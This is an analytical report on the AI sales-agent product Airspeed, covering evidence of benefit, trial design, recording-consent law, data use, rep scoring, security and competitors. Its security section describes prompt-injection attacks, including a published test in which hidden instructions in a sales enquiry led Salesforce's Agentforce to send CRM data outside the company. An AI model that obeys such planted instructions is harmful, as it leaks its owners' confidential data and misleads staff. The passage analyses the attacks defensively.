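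Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and didn't register the study in advance, and some of his figures are hard to reconcile. He compared Javo with GPT-5.2 in an identical chat window, so the difference between them could affect only the 8% of visitors who wrote a message. These visitors bought 21.6% more often with Javo, yet revenue from all visitors was 16.9% higher. If orders were the same size, the 8% who wrote would have to account for 78% of all revenue, but his planning assumptions imply that they make about 29% of purchases. Chance or larger orders might explain the result, but it is a poor basis for estimating what an AI seller is worth. Selling sofas in a chat window is also very different from getting a finance director to approve a contract.

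### Hours, records and sales

A company can get saved hours, complete records or extra sales without getting the other two, though Airspeed's supporters tend to treat them as one benefit. Foleon's $193,000 claim, for example, is mainly about saved time.

If a rep who talks to buyers for 15 hours a week saves two hours of weekly paperwork and spends both on selling, selling time rises by 13%. Sales would rise by 13% only if the rep had enough equally good prospects to fill the extra time. Usually the rep is already working on the best prospects, so each extra hour produces less than the original hours did.

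*Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) also infers higher sales from saved time. Its AI advises telephone salespeople when to give up on a call. Applied to past calls at a large European telecommunications firm, it would have cut the time spent on failed calls by 54% while keeping nearly all the sales. The paper also estimates a rise of up to 37% in expected sales, assuming that staff would use the saved time to make more calls. That assumption is reasonable in telemarketing, where there are always more people to call, but a rep working on twenty large deals can't start another whenever a call ends early.

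More activity doesn't guarantee a matching rise in sales. In the pharmaceutical experiment, the successful group had 40% more meetings but only 16% more sales. Complete records are even less directly tied to revenue, but they should improve forecasts and keep colleagues from asking customers questions they have already answered. Those benefits may be reason enough to buy the software.

### A fair trial of Airspeed

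Comparing teams that use Airspeed with teams that don't would be misleading. East Carolina University's *Study shows benefit with GenAI for sales* (2026) reports that among 161 salespeople at a large business-to-business company, support from senior managers led to more use of AI, and AI use was associated with better sales performance. This held at every level of experience. But managers who push a new tool may also hire better people, train them more or give them better prospects, and good sellers may be quicker to try new software. Without random assignment, nobody can tell how much of the difference in performance came from the AI.

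A trial at an Airspeed customer should therefore assign teams at random to three groups: one that keeps its current tools, one that gets Airspeed's call recording, summaries and CRM sync without the agents, and one that gets all of these plus the agents. Comparing the last two groups would show what the agents add beyond the other features. This is easy to arrange because administrators can already switch agents on and off for each user. Both Airspeed groups should get the same amount of training and attention, to avoid the problem with the pharmaceutical experiment.

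In a field trial, assigning whole teams is better than assigning individual reps, because a rep who gets a good tip from an AI agent will share it with nearby colleagues. Wu and Xu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Employee Performance*, planned such a trial with about 500 people who sell courses in China, in 40 groups of about 12. But teammates share a manager and a market, so 12 of them provide less information than 12 unrelated reps.

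A trial also needs to keep each customer in one group. In the expense-software sale, the manufacturer deals with a junior rep, a senior rep and a colleague in customer success. If only one of them has the agents, the sale belongs partly to both groups. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, avoid this in a trial at a large technology firm by putting every employee a customer talks to in the same group. The trial involves thousands of sales and support staff, and its AI listens to calls and makes suggestions, so it is the closest match to Airspeed's coaching. No results have been published yet. Bloom and Moore registered the study in May 2026, after the experiment had run and the firm had analysed some of the outcomes, so registration protects less than usual against reporting only the flattering results.

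For Airspeed, the main outcome should be revenue from signed contracts per rep, counting everyone in a group whether or not they used the product. The figures should come from invoices because Airspeed changes what goes into the CRM, so a group using it could appear to have more active deals just because the software recorded them better. The trial also has to last long enough for deals to close. For business-to-business tests, *VALOR* (2026) describes a process that checks whether a prospect becomes a possible deal, then whether it buys, and allows 90 days before feeding back the final results. The manufacturer in the example took ten weeks from demo to signature, and bigger sales take longer, so many deals would still be open at the end of a 90-day trial.

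The hardest requirement to meet is the size of the trial. Suppose reps normally win 20% of their deals and the agents raise this to 22%, a valuable improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a trial needs about 6,500 deals in each of three groups, or 19,500 in all. Thirty reps who each open five deals a month produce 1,800 a year, so 11 companies of that size would need a year to finish the trial. Even more companies would be needed because results within a team tend to be similar. A customer like Foleon could not do this alone, but Airspeed has about 200 customers and could organise it.

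The same trial could test the coaching claim if the researchers ranked the reps by sales before it began, then compared average reps who have the agents with average reps who don't. Looking only at whether coached reps improved would overstate the agents' effect, especially for the lowest-ranked reps, because people tend to do better after an unusually bad quarter even without help.

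## Recorded calls, privacy and security

By the time the manufacturer signs in July, Airspeed holds a lot of information about people who never chose to use it. It has their emails to the rep and recordings of what they said about the old contract, the budget and the American subsidiary. With access to this information, the current supplier could make a better offer in time, and a rival bidder would know what price to beat.

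The selling firm has given Airspeed much more information. Airspeed can read the sales reps' calendars, and can read and change the firm's CRM, which contains similar details about every other buyer. Glyphic's *Privacy Policy* (2023), still on its website in April 2025, listed meeting recordings, calendar events, emails and passwords as sensitive information the company may collect. The finance manager has no contract with Airspeed. She relies on the seller to tell her about the recording and on Airspeed to keep it safe.

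### Who has to agree to a recording

UK law doesn't generally require everyone on a business call to consent to a recording. But a recording of an identifiable person is personal data under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so a firm needs a legal ground to record and must tell participants who is recording, why, and how long it will keep the file. Firms often rely on "legitimate interests", which means weighing their own reasons against the effect on the people they record. A firm that uses recordings both to coach staff and to keep a record of what buyers agreed to must justify and disclose each purpose.

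The EU's GDPR has the same basic requirements, but member states can be much stricter. In Germany, recording a private conversation without the speakers' permission is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. A British rep who calls a buyer in Munich should get a clear yes before the software starts recording.

US federal law requires only one participant to consent to a recording, and the rep can be that participant. About a dozen states, including California, Illinois and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone's consent. A company can't avoid this by basing its sales team in another state. In 2006, California's Supreme Court applied the state's law to calls that a brokerage's staff in Georgia had recorded with clients in California.

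*Otter.ai Privacy Class Action* (Levine, 2026) explains that Californian law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual loss. If a team of 20 reps records 2,000 calls a month and 5% of those calls include one Californian who hasn't agreed to be recorded, the firm risks $500,000 in damages a month.

An announcement at the start of the call is the simplest protection, because someone who hears it and stays has arguably agreed. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* cites a 2023 case in which a California court dismissed claims against a bank partly because the plaintiff had implicitly consented to recording. Airspeed's software can make this announcement aloud and in the meeting chat, but according to Glyphic's *Recording Preferences (Organization Defaults)* (2026), an administrator can switch off both versions for the whole company.

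Outsiders would then have to notice an extra name in the list of participants, or a warning from the meeting platform. The customer chooses the name. Glyphic's *Airspeed Copilot Name* suggests something like "Acme Notetaker", and advises against "Recorder" for customers who want to "reduce the chance of being mistaken for a third-party tool". The advice is odd, because Airspeed is a third party and a buyer might want to know that. According to Glyphic's *Airspeed Notetaker* (2026), Google Meet now flags outside recording bots as a potential risk and offers "Deny" as the default, so somebody in the meeting has to let them in deliberately.

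### The case against Otter.ai

A lawsuit in California is testing how these old wiretapping laws apply to AI notetakers. Justin Brewer had no Otter.ai account, but in February 2025 he joined a Zoom meeting where the company's transcription software was running, according to Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*. He sued in August, and in October the court combined his case with three others.

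The plaintiffs allege that Otter records people without everyone's consent, creates voiceprints to recognise them in later meetings, and trains its AI on the recordings. Otter denies wrongdoing and argues that it only provides a service for the account holder, so it can't be an outsider listening in.

In August 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee allowed the main claims against Otter.ai to go ahead under the federal wiretap law, California's privacy law and the Illinois law on biometric data. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that some plaintiffs hadn't adequately shown that they could reasonably expect privacy. At this stage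 a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Lee hasn't found that Otter broke the law.

Her reasoning matters for Airspeed. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Lee found it plausible that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing AI models. A vendor that does this can count as an eavesdropper under California law, whereas one that only stores a recording for its customer is more like a tape recorder.

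A year earlier, the same court had let a similar case proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI answers restaurants' phones. The plaintiff had called Domino's Pizza, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). Some Californian judges ask whether the vendor uses the conversations for itself, while others ask only whether it could. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that no clear rule exists yet and that both plaintiffs and defendants have won early rulings. Airspeed would find the second test hard to pass, because any company that stores transcripts could train on them. Its best defence would be a contract that forbids such training.

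Airspeed's handling of consent resembles a practice challenged in the lawsuit against Otter. Otter's privacy policy leaves it to customers to get consent from the other people on a call, and the plaintiffs argue that this isn't enough, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). Glyphic's 2023 policy likewise required anyone supplying another person's information to guarantee that the person had consented. ZwillGen advises software companies to get consent themselves or make the product unusable without it. Airspeed could partly follow this advice by removing the option to turn off announcements for calls with outsiders.

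The Illinois claims depend on voiceprints. Airspeed has to work out who is speaking, but it doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it stores voiceprints or relies on the meeting platform's speaker labels. A customer with buyers in Illinois has reason to ask which it does, because the state requires written permission before a company collects a voiceprint.

### What Airspeed may do with the data

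Glyphic promises in *Does Airspeed use my data to train models?* (2026) not to use emails, transcripts or CRM entries to train models "that benefit other customers". This covers what buyers probably fear most, that a competitor will benefit from a shared model Airspeed trained on the finance manager's remarks. Airspeed could still train a model on one customer's calls for that customer alone, which most customers would presumably accept.

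The promise is less clear about uses other than training. If Airspeed used real calls to build its tests for choosing language models, every customer would benefit from somebody's data even though no model had been trained on it. Airspeed also says that all processing is "solely to provide the service to your organization", which seems to rule out such use, but a company could argue that testing is part of providing the service.

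The policy also doesn't mention the companies whose language models analyse the calls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally promise not to train on data from paying business customers by default, but they may keep it for a while to check for misuse. A customer should ask what terms Airspeed has with each company.

Airspeed gives two reasons to believe its promise. The first is its claim that its status as a "service provider" under California's consumer privacy law "legally prohibits" it from training shared models on customer data. That overstates the law, because California's regulations let a service provider use personal information to improve its services. Their example is an email marketing company that studies how people respond to one client's emails, then offers the improved service to everyone.

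Airspeed's data processing agreement, which sets out how it may handle customers' personal data, is better evidence. It reportedly lets Airspeed use that data only as needed to provide the service and rules out any secondary purpose. But the restriction applies to "Customer Personal Data". A discount or contract clause with the names removed may not be personal data, so a customer that wants to protect its prices should also check the confidentiality terms.

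Airspeed doesn't appear to publish the agreement or a list of its subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customer data on its behalf. Besides the model suppliers, they probably include MongoDB, which describes how Glyphic uses its database to search sales calls. In the 2023 privacy policy, Glyphic named only analytics and marketing tools such as Google Analytics and MailChimp. European customers can insist on a fuller list because the GDPR requires a processor to get its customer's authorisation before using subprocessors.

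Glyphic also wrote in that policy that it stored or processed data in the UK, Ireland and the United States, and would delete personal information within 29 days of an account's deletion. The finance manager has no account, so she would normally have to ask the firm that sold her the software to have her recording removed, and that firm would then have to instruct Airspeed.

### Scoring reps from their calls

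Airspeed also lets managers monitor reps. It can score every call against a list of skills, usually from 1 to 5, and combine the scores into a weighted average. According to Glyphic's *How to use Airspeed for rep coaching* (2026), managers can get a weekly summary that highlights two or three reps who did unusually well or badly. They can also ask an agent which reps score lowest. Airspeed tells customers to treat scores as a development tool, "not a punishment mechanism", but recommends exporting them to Excel for quarterly performance reviews.

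A mistake in the transcript can therefore affect a rep's review. Suppose the review averages five equally weighted skills, and a rep deserves a 4 for asking good questions about the buyer's problems and gets a 3 for each of the other skills. The average is 3.2. If the software attributes the questions to the buyer, the rep gets a 1 for that skill and the average falls to 2.6. Each score comes with an explanation and a link to the recording, so the rep can challenge it, but only after seeing it.

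Airspeed recommends showing scores only to managers for about the first two weeks, while they check the scores against their own judgment. That is sensible for accuracy, but in both the UK and the EU, an employer generally has to tell staff about monitoring, including this scoring, before it starts. In Germany, an employer with a works council usually also needs its agreement.

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so it regulates this kind of monitoring mainly through data protection law. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, expects employers to assess the risks before they start any monitoring that could seriously affect workers. A firm that automatically cut the commission of every rep who averaged under 2.75 would be making a significant decision without human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made such decisions easier to justify in the UK, but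 workers still have the right to receive an explanation, contest the decision and have a person review it. The EU's GDPR permits such decisions only in limited circumstances. A firm doesn't avoid these rules by having a manager approve the spreadsheet's results without considering them, because the human involvement has to be meaningful.

The EU's AI Act treats software that evaluates people's performance at work as high-risk. The supplier must therefore manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight, and the employer must use it as instructed, keep its logs and inform workers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, give practical examples. These include tools that assess performance or monitor behaviour, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

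Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* notes that some systems doing only minor tasks are exempt from the high-risk category, but not if they profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work, so Airspeed's scorecards almost certainly don't qualify. Plain call summaries probably aren't high-risk. An Amsterdam customer such as Foleon could therefore have very different duties depending on whether it turns the scorecards on.

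These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the existing bans weren't delayed.

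| AI Act rule | Applies from | Relevance to Airspeed's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring workers' emotions from biometric data | 2 February 2025 | Would cover software that judges a rep's mood by voice |
| Most transparency duties, and national authorities' enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | A seller would have to tell buyers about software that reads emotion in their voices |
| Duties for standalone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Very probably cover scorecards |
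| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | None |

### Inferring emotion

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work covers only emotions or intentions inferred from biometric data, as Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains. The Commission's examples of banned uses include voice recognition that tracks anger in call centre staff. The ban doesn't cover inferring emotion from written text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*.

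Airspeed scores skills such as rapport and active listening, which come close to judging feelings, but it scores them from the transcript. Glyphic's *Coaching* also describes statistics on how fast reps talk and how much of the call they spend talking, but measuring speed isn't the same as inferring nervousness from it. The scorecards as documented therefore appear to be legal under this rule. They might become illegal in the EU if Airspeed gave a model the recording and used it to judge from the rep's tone of voice whether they sounded confident.

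The Commission's guidelines seem to allow emotion recognition for training staff if the results don't affect how the employer assesses or promotes them. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), which discusses software that analyses the emotions of sales call agents, warns that this exception isn't in the Act. Even if the exception holds, it wouldn't cover a company that exported the scores for performance reviews.

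The ban on emotion recognition in the workplace doesn't cover call centre customers or people in shops, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. It probably doesn't protect a finance manager on a sales call either, because although she is at work, the seller isn't her employer. Sellers can avoid the problem by leaving reps to read the buyer's voice, as Liska prefers. The UK has no specific ban, but its regulator warned in 2022 that emotion analysis was immature and could discriminate.

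### Certificates and a penetration test

*Where AI Takes Action*, on Glyphic's website, claims that the company is "SOC 2 Type II certified, GDPR and HIPAA compliant". Glyphic had earlier announced a SOC 2 Type I audit, which covers whether a company's security controls are well designed on a given date. A Type II audit is much more useful because it covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. Customers should ask for the Type II report and read any exceptions the auditor found. No government body certifies compliance with HIPAA, the American law on health information.

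Testers from the security firm Oneleet also spent a week attacking Glyphic's systems. Glyphic says they found problems, its engineers fixed them, a second test came back clean, and the overall rating was "Excellent". That is a good sign, and more informative than a claim of compliance. But the test very probably didn't cover web triggers and Agent Connections, because Glyphic published the result in a February and Airspeed first documented those features in July 2026.

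### Stolen access tokens

In August 2025 thieves copied data from the Salesforce databases of more than 700 organisations. They used access tokens belonging to Drift, a website chat tool owned by the sales software company Salesloft, rather than a flaw in Salesforce. When an administrator connects such a tool to a CRM, the CRM gives it a token, a long secret code that the tool sends with each request instead of a password or a login code from somebody's phone. Anyone else who has the token can usually do the same until it expires or the CRM cancels it.

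Salesloft found that the attackers first got into its GitHub account, where it kept its code, and then into Drift's cloud systems, where they took customers' tokens. Google's security researchers reported that the attackers used the tokens for at least ten days and searched the copied records for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare, a security company, found 104 of its own keys in the stolen text of customer support cases. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

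Nobody appears to have reported a theft like this at Airspeed. But like Drift, Airspeed has to maintain working access to many customers' systems to do its job. If an attacker stole the tokens for all of its roughly 200 customers, each customer's own passwords and login checks would offer little protection.

The read-only rule for Agent Connections may not stop someone with a stolen token from changing data. Airspeed connects to tools such as Notion through OAuth, the standard system for issuing tokens. If Airspeed asks Notion only for permission to read, a stolen token can't change anything. But if the token allows changes and only Airspeed's software prevents them, a thief can make changes by using the token directly. Airspeed doesn't specify which method it uses. The CRM token must allow changes in either case, because CRM sync depends on them.

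A customer can reduce the damage in advance by connecting Airspeed through a separate CRM account that can access only the records and fields Airspeed needs. If Airspeed can supply its servers' addresses, the customer can also set the CRM to let that account connect only from those addresses. An alert for unusually large downloads would help too. Reps should also keep passwords out of CRM notes, although a buyer may still read one out on a recorded call.

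### Instructions from strangers

Prompt injection can expose data without a stolen token. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text, and it can treat part of the material as an instruction. In September 2025 the security company Noma Security published a test of this attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's own AI agents. The researchers posed as a potential customer and sent a sales enquiry containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions and sent CRM data outside the company. Salesforce fixed the flaw by restricting where its agents could send data.

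Airspeed's agents also read text written by outsiders. When a web trigger fires, Airspeed puts a summary of outside web pages into the agent's prompt. Summarizing probably removes some malicious instructions, but it can't be relied on to remove them all. Emails and support tickets also come from outside, and a buyer could speak a malicious instruction during a recorded call.

If the expense-software firm had an agent that watches for news about its prospects, somebody could try to mislead it by publishing a fake announcement with hidden instructions. The read-only rule would stop the agent from changing anything in Notion, Pylon or PostHog, but it wouldn't keep the firm's data secret, because the agent could still read whatever its owner can, potentially including every recorded call and all the prices in the CRM.

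Getting the data out would be harder than in the Agentforce case, because Airspeed's documented agents send their results to the customer's own staff. Web search is a possible weak point because queries leave the company and could contain confidential text. It isn't publicly documented whether Airspeed filters these queries. The agent could also do harm without leaking anything, for example by falsely telling the sales team that the manufacturer's budget has been cancelled. A rep who believed this would stop calling.

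Customers that collect agents' results through Airspeed's API face a further risk if their own program turns each result into a CRM record or an email. A misleading result could then cause changes that Airspeed's agents can't make themselves.

Filters that catch most attacks aren't enough, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Limiting what a misled agent can reach is safer. The firm could give its news agent an owner who can't open private calls or see prices, leave Notion and the other tools disconnected, and send the results to one person who checks the original article before telling the team.

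## Competitors and what could protect Airspeed from them

A company that lets Airspeed's agents read its data could give a dozen other products much the same access. Sacra considers call recording a commodity because notetakers such as Fathom have free plans, so suppliers now compete over what happens after the call.

Salesforce and HubSpot sell the CRMs that already hold customers' data. Gong, Outreach, and Clari with Salesloft already sell call analysis, forecasting or email scheduling to large sales teams. Start-ups such as Attention, Momentum, 11x and Dreamteam have built products around AI. Claude and ChatGPT are general assistants that can connect to a CRM.

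### What rival agents can read and change

Salesforce has an agent for some of the CRM updates that Airspeed doesn't make by default. The agent reads emails, calls and meetings overnight, then suggests changes to fields such as the deal stage and next step, according to *How an AI CRM System Generated 1M+ Recommendations While Maintaining Data Integrity*, which a Salesforce employee co-wrote. After the expense-software demo on Tuesday 12 May, the rep might find a suggestion on Wednesday morning to move the deal to a later stage, with a link to the words that prompted it.

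The seller can accept the change himself. An administrator can also turn on "Update Fields Autonomously", a setting described in Salesforce's *Test Your Agent*, and companies can allow autonomous updates one field at a time. Before showing a suggestion, the system checks that the seller has permission to see the data behind it, a check that Airspeed does not document.

The Salesforce agent produces 1.04 million suggestions a month for 13,000 sellers, or 80 per seller. Salesforce credits it with a 75% cut in time spent on manual updates but doesn't explain how it measured this. Airspeed is faster, because it writes to the CRM within minutes of a call. The Salesforce agent's overnight delay hardly matters for a forecast, but it would matter for a follow-up email.

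Outreach, whose software schedules reps' emails and calls, also has an agent that can update deals with or without a rep's approval. Outreach's *Deal Agent FAQ*, last modified in August 2026, says the agent can fill in text, numbers, percentages and single-choice fields. It can't select several options in a list, and a rep has to select the person who controls the budget. By default, the agent replaces the old value in most fields and ignores it when working out the new one.

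In the expense-software sale, Outreach's agent could replace the $60,000 deal value with $40,000, the amount the finance manager said she could "probably" find. If the rep rejected the change and the manager repeated the figure on the next call, the agent would suggest it again, because it doesn't keep a record of rejections. Outreach reasonably wants the agent to pick up changes in circumstances, but Airspeed's default of not changing existing numbers is safer.

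General assistants can do some of this work too. According to HubSpot's October 2026 instructions, Anthropic's assistant Claude can read, create and update contacts, deals, tasks, notes and records of calls and emails. It can change up to ten records at a time but can't delete anything, even a phone number. HubSpot recommends requiring the user's approval before each change, although users can turn this off.

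ChatGPT can also update records, according to HubSpot's *Take Action with ChatGPT*. An assistant from the workplace-search company Glean can change a deal's stage and closing date in Salesforce after the user confirms, according to Glean's *Update Salesforce opportunity*.

A sales manager with a paid Claude subscription could therefore ask Claude to find every open deal with no activity in 14 days, one of Airspeed's own examples of an agent, and create a task for each rep. But she would have to remember to ask, and Claude would have information about a call only if somebody had logged it in HubSpot.

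| Product | What starts it | What it reads | What it can change | Who approves a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's sales agent | An overnight run | Emails, calls, meetings and CRM data | Deal fields, including the next step | The seller, or nobody if an administrator allows it |
| Outreach's Deal Agent | New calls and other activity on a deal | Recorded calls, emails and deal fields | Text, number, percentage and single-choice fields | The rep, or nobody if automatic updates are on |
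| Claude connected to HubSpot | A typed request | Most CRM records, including logged calls and emails | Most of the same records, without deleting | The user, unless approval is off |
| Airspeed's agents | A click or one of four automatic triggers | Calls, CRM data, the web and connected tools | No documented changes; separate sync settings update the CRM | Staff act on the results themselves |

The table weakens Airspeed's claim that it has gone further than rivals in acting on information. On paper, its agents do less to a customer record than Salesforce's or Outreach's, although its sync settings narrow the gap. But Airspeed offers a wider choice of triggers, and it can produce handoff notes and coaching briefs as well as fill in fields.

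Sacra considers Attention the start-up most similar to Airspeed because it also captures calls, updates the CRM, drafts follow-ups and coaches reps. Momentum works on top of software a company already has, including Gong, so a Gong customer that wants more automation can add Momentum without replacing anything. This makes Gong customers harder for Airspeed to win.

Dreamteam wants to replace the CRM. *Goodbye, manual work* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a "company brain" that takes in meetings, emails and information from other tools. Four agents research accounts, prepare meetings and follow-ups, watch for deals at risk and run the CRM. This description comes from news coverage of a funding round. Similar coverage of Airspeed described more autonomy than its help pages documented, so the description of Dreamteam isn't comparable with the table.

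### How much the rivals have raised

On 16 November 2026, Dreamteam announced its $53 million in funding, which is more than twice Airspeed's total. The venture firm Accel led the combined seed round and Series A.

| Start-up | Disclosed funding | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 11x | More than $70 million | All rounds, including a $50 million Series B |
| Dreamteam | $53 million | Seed round and Series A |
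| Airspeed | More than $25 million | Pre-seed round and Series A |
| Attention | $3.1 million | Sacra's figure, which may be out of date |

If each company employed 100 people at an average cost of $150,000 a year and had no revenue, Dreamteam's $53 million would last about three and a half years and Airspeed's new $20 million would last 16 months. But Dreamteam has more to spend its money on, because it must persuade companies to move all their customer records, while Airspeed connects to the CRM they already use.

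The established companies also have the advantage of existing customers. Gong has more than 5,000, according to Sacra, or about 25 times as many as Airspeed. Sacra also reports that Clari and Salesloft completed their merger in December 2025, which put forecasting, call analysis and scheduled emails under one owner. In April 2026 the merged company began a push to open up its data, which Sacra thinks makes it a direct competitor of Airspeed. A sales team that already buys all three tools from one supplier would need a good reason to add a fourth from Airspeed.

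### The reports about 11x

11x shows why a big funding round is weak evidence that a product works. Hasan Sukkar founded the company in 2022 to sell agents that contact potential customers by email and phone. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in *Investing in 11x* that 11x's email agent got three times as many responses as human reps, and that the company's agents "actually work".

In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that 11x had displayed the logos of companies that weren't its customers. One of them, the sales-data company ZoomInfo, said it had never given permission. More seriously, 11x was accused of overstating its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of subscriptions that a company expects to continue. OnlyCFO explains in *AI Company Accused of Fraud?* that many early customers had one-year contracts they could leave after three months. 11x allegedly counted the full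 year's value from the start and kept counting it after customers had left.

Suppose 100 customers sign such contracts at $50,000 a year, for a headline ARR of $5 million. If 75 of them leave after three months, the company collects about $2.2 million that year, and only $1.25 million recurs, a quarter of the headline figure.

Former staff also criticised the product. Wilkins reports in *Startup Reportedly Claimed Fake Clients as Its AI-Powered Sales Bot Flailed* that early customers left because the product invented information about clients and dropped scheduled meetings. One employee estimated that 70% to 80% of customers left.

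11x called the retention claims misleading. It acknowledged that many early customers had left but said it now kept 79% of revenue. Both figures could be right, because they describe different groups of customers. Even 79% isn't especially good, since a company that keeps that share each year has about half its original revenue left after three years.

Sukkar admitted that the company had mismanaged customer logos, and said it had nearly $70 million in cash. Andreessen Horowitz denied that it was suing, and both lead investors publicly defended the company. OnlyCFO thought poor processes were a more likely explanation than deliberate fraud. Tech.eu's *Founder of a16z-backed 11x steps down as CEO* (2025) reports that Sukkar stepped down that May, saying that a growing company needed different leadership.

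There are no such reports about Airspeed. But ARR has no standard definition, so two suppliers can announce the same figure for very different businesses. The share of customers still paying a year after signing would be a better way to compare them, with trials and early exits counted separately.

### How Airspeed sells, and what it costs

Customers see a demonstration, agree terms with a salesperson and sign an order form, according to Sacra. They can't sign up online. Airspeed's analyst then sets up the agents and matches Airspeed's output to the customer's CRM fields. The analyst is a senior specialist in revenue operations, the work of running a sales team's CRM and other tools.

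G2's *Airspeed (formerly Glyphic)* lists the price as "Custom". GetApp lists a starting price of $750 per user but doesn't specify whether that is monthly or yearly.

The $750 price per seller is much more likely to be annual than monthly. The product would then cost Foleon $22,500 a year for its 30 sellers, which fits the company's statement that it paid for itself in under two months. By the earlier estimate, the hours saved in two months would be worth between $24,000 and $40,000. At $750 a month, the same team would cost $270,000 a year, and even the higher estimate would cover only 15% of that. However, Foleon may have negotiated its own price, and directory listings go out of date.

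Selling this way is expensive for a small company. Suppose an analyst costs Airspeed $150,000 a year and can set up 15 customers, while a salesperson costs $200,000 and signs 20. With these invented figures, each new customer costs $20,000 before Airspeed pays an engineer or a language-model supplier. A customer with 30 users at $750 a year would cover this within the first year. A team of five would pay $3,750 a year and take more than five years to cover it.

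Setup fees help, but they make the product harder to sell to small teams. Airspeed must also keep hiring, since 200 new customers a year would need 13 or 14 such analysts. Sacra sees this as a limit on growth and expects lower profit margins than at companies that sell only software. But the analyst's work also makes Airspeed harder to replace. A customer that leaves has to rebuild its agents and field settings elsewhere, and Airspeed's analyst may be one of the people who know how they work.

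### How hard the memory is to copy

DN Capital argues instead that systems of action like Airspeed's are defensible because of "the contextual memory they build from every interaction". A customer might reasonably hesitate to replace an agent that can draw on two years of calls with one that lacks that history.

But customers can take much of that memory to a competitor. Airspeed already benefits from call histories being portable, since it imports recordings from Gong. In November 2025 it launched an API that gives customers access to their transcripts and the information extracted from them, according to Sacra. A customer could use this to move the transcripts to a rival, whose language model could process them again.

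The sales team in the earlier example, with 2,000 half-hour calls a month, produces 108 million words a year. That is about 144 million tokens, the pieces of text that language models process and their suppliers charge for. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a rival could process a year of calls for $144. If it used a model ten times as expensive and processed everything ten times, it would pay $14,400, slightly less than the $15,000 a year for 20 reps on Airspeed at $750 each. Switching would still take work, because prompts, settings and users' corrections are harder to transfer than transcripts.

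Old calls also become less useful. The manufacturer signed about ten weeks after its demo, so a new supplier that had recorded calls for ten weeks would have most of the important information about similar open deals. Older calls are more useful for renewals, or for spotting patterns such as finance chiefs blocking a certain kind of deal. Starting again with a new supplier would hurt a company with two-year sales cycles more than one that closes deals in a month.

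The memory is even less useful for attracting new customers. Airspeed promises not to use one customer's data to train models that benefit others, so its 201st customer gains nothing directly from the calls of the first 200. That is a good promise, but it prevents Airspeed from building an advantage that grows with every new customer. Gong has a graph trained on billions of interactions, according to Sacra. DN Capital's argument is therefore a better explanation of why an existing customer might stay than of why Airspeed would beat a larger company.

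### Who controls access to the data

Some of Airspeed's memory comes from its competitors' systems. Salesforce, which owns Slack, has already used a May 2025 rule change to stop Glean and other apps from storing Slack data long term, according to *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (Reuters, in Cyprus Mail, 2025). Salesforce said it was protecting customer data.

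Salesforce still lets outside apps search Slack in real time, but they have to search again each time they need the data instead of keeping a permanent copy. Airspeed's help pages describe Slack mainly as a place to send results, so the change probably did Airspeed little harm. A similar rule for the CRM would do much more harm, because Airspeed keeps its own dated copies of CRM fields.

SAP, whose software runs finance and supply chains at many large companies, adopted a stricter rule in April 2026, banning outside AI agents from calling its interfaces directly and requiring them to go through its own assistant, Joule. A security patch enforced the ban in June, according to Huxiu's *企业AI智能体管理分裂* (2026). Two months before the ban, a survey by a German-speaking user group found that only 3% of customers used SAP's own AI in live operations, though SAP questioned the sample.

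When Salesforce showed an agent entering suppliers into SAP's system at a conference, critics asked whether this broke SAP's policy. Salesforce replied that the agent used SAP's ordinary user interface rather than its protected interfaces, according to Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence*. Experts disagreed about whether that was allowed.

Salesforce has tended to allow access to its own CRM and look for ways to charge for it. Salesforce (2025) announced a test version of servers that connect outside assistants to its data through MCP, a standard created by Anthropic. Its chief revenue officer, Miguel Milano, later told analysts that the company wanted a fair way to "monetize those new interactions", according to a report carried by longform.social.

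In October 2026, The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that Salesforce planned to make companies register outside agents, as a step towards charging for their use. On 3 December, LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) described pricing under which the more autonomous agents use paid credits when they work through Salesforce's MCP server.

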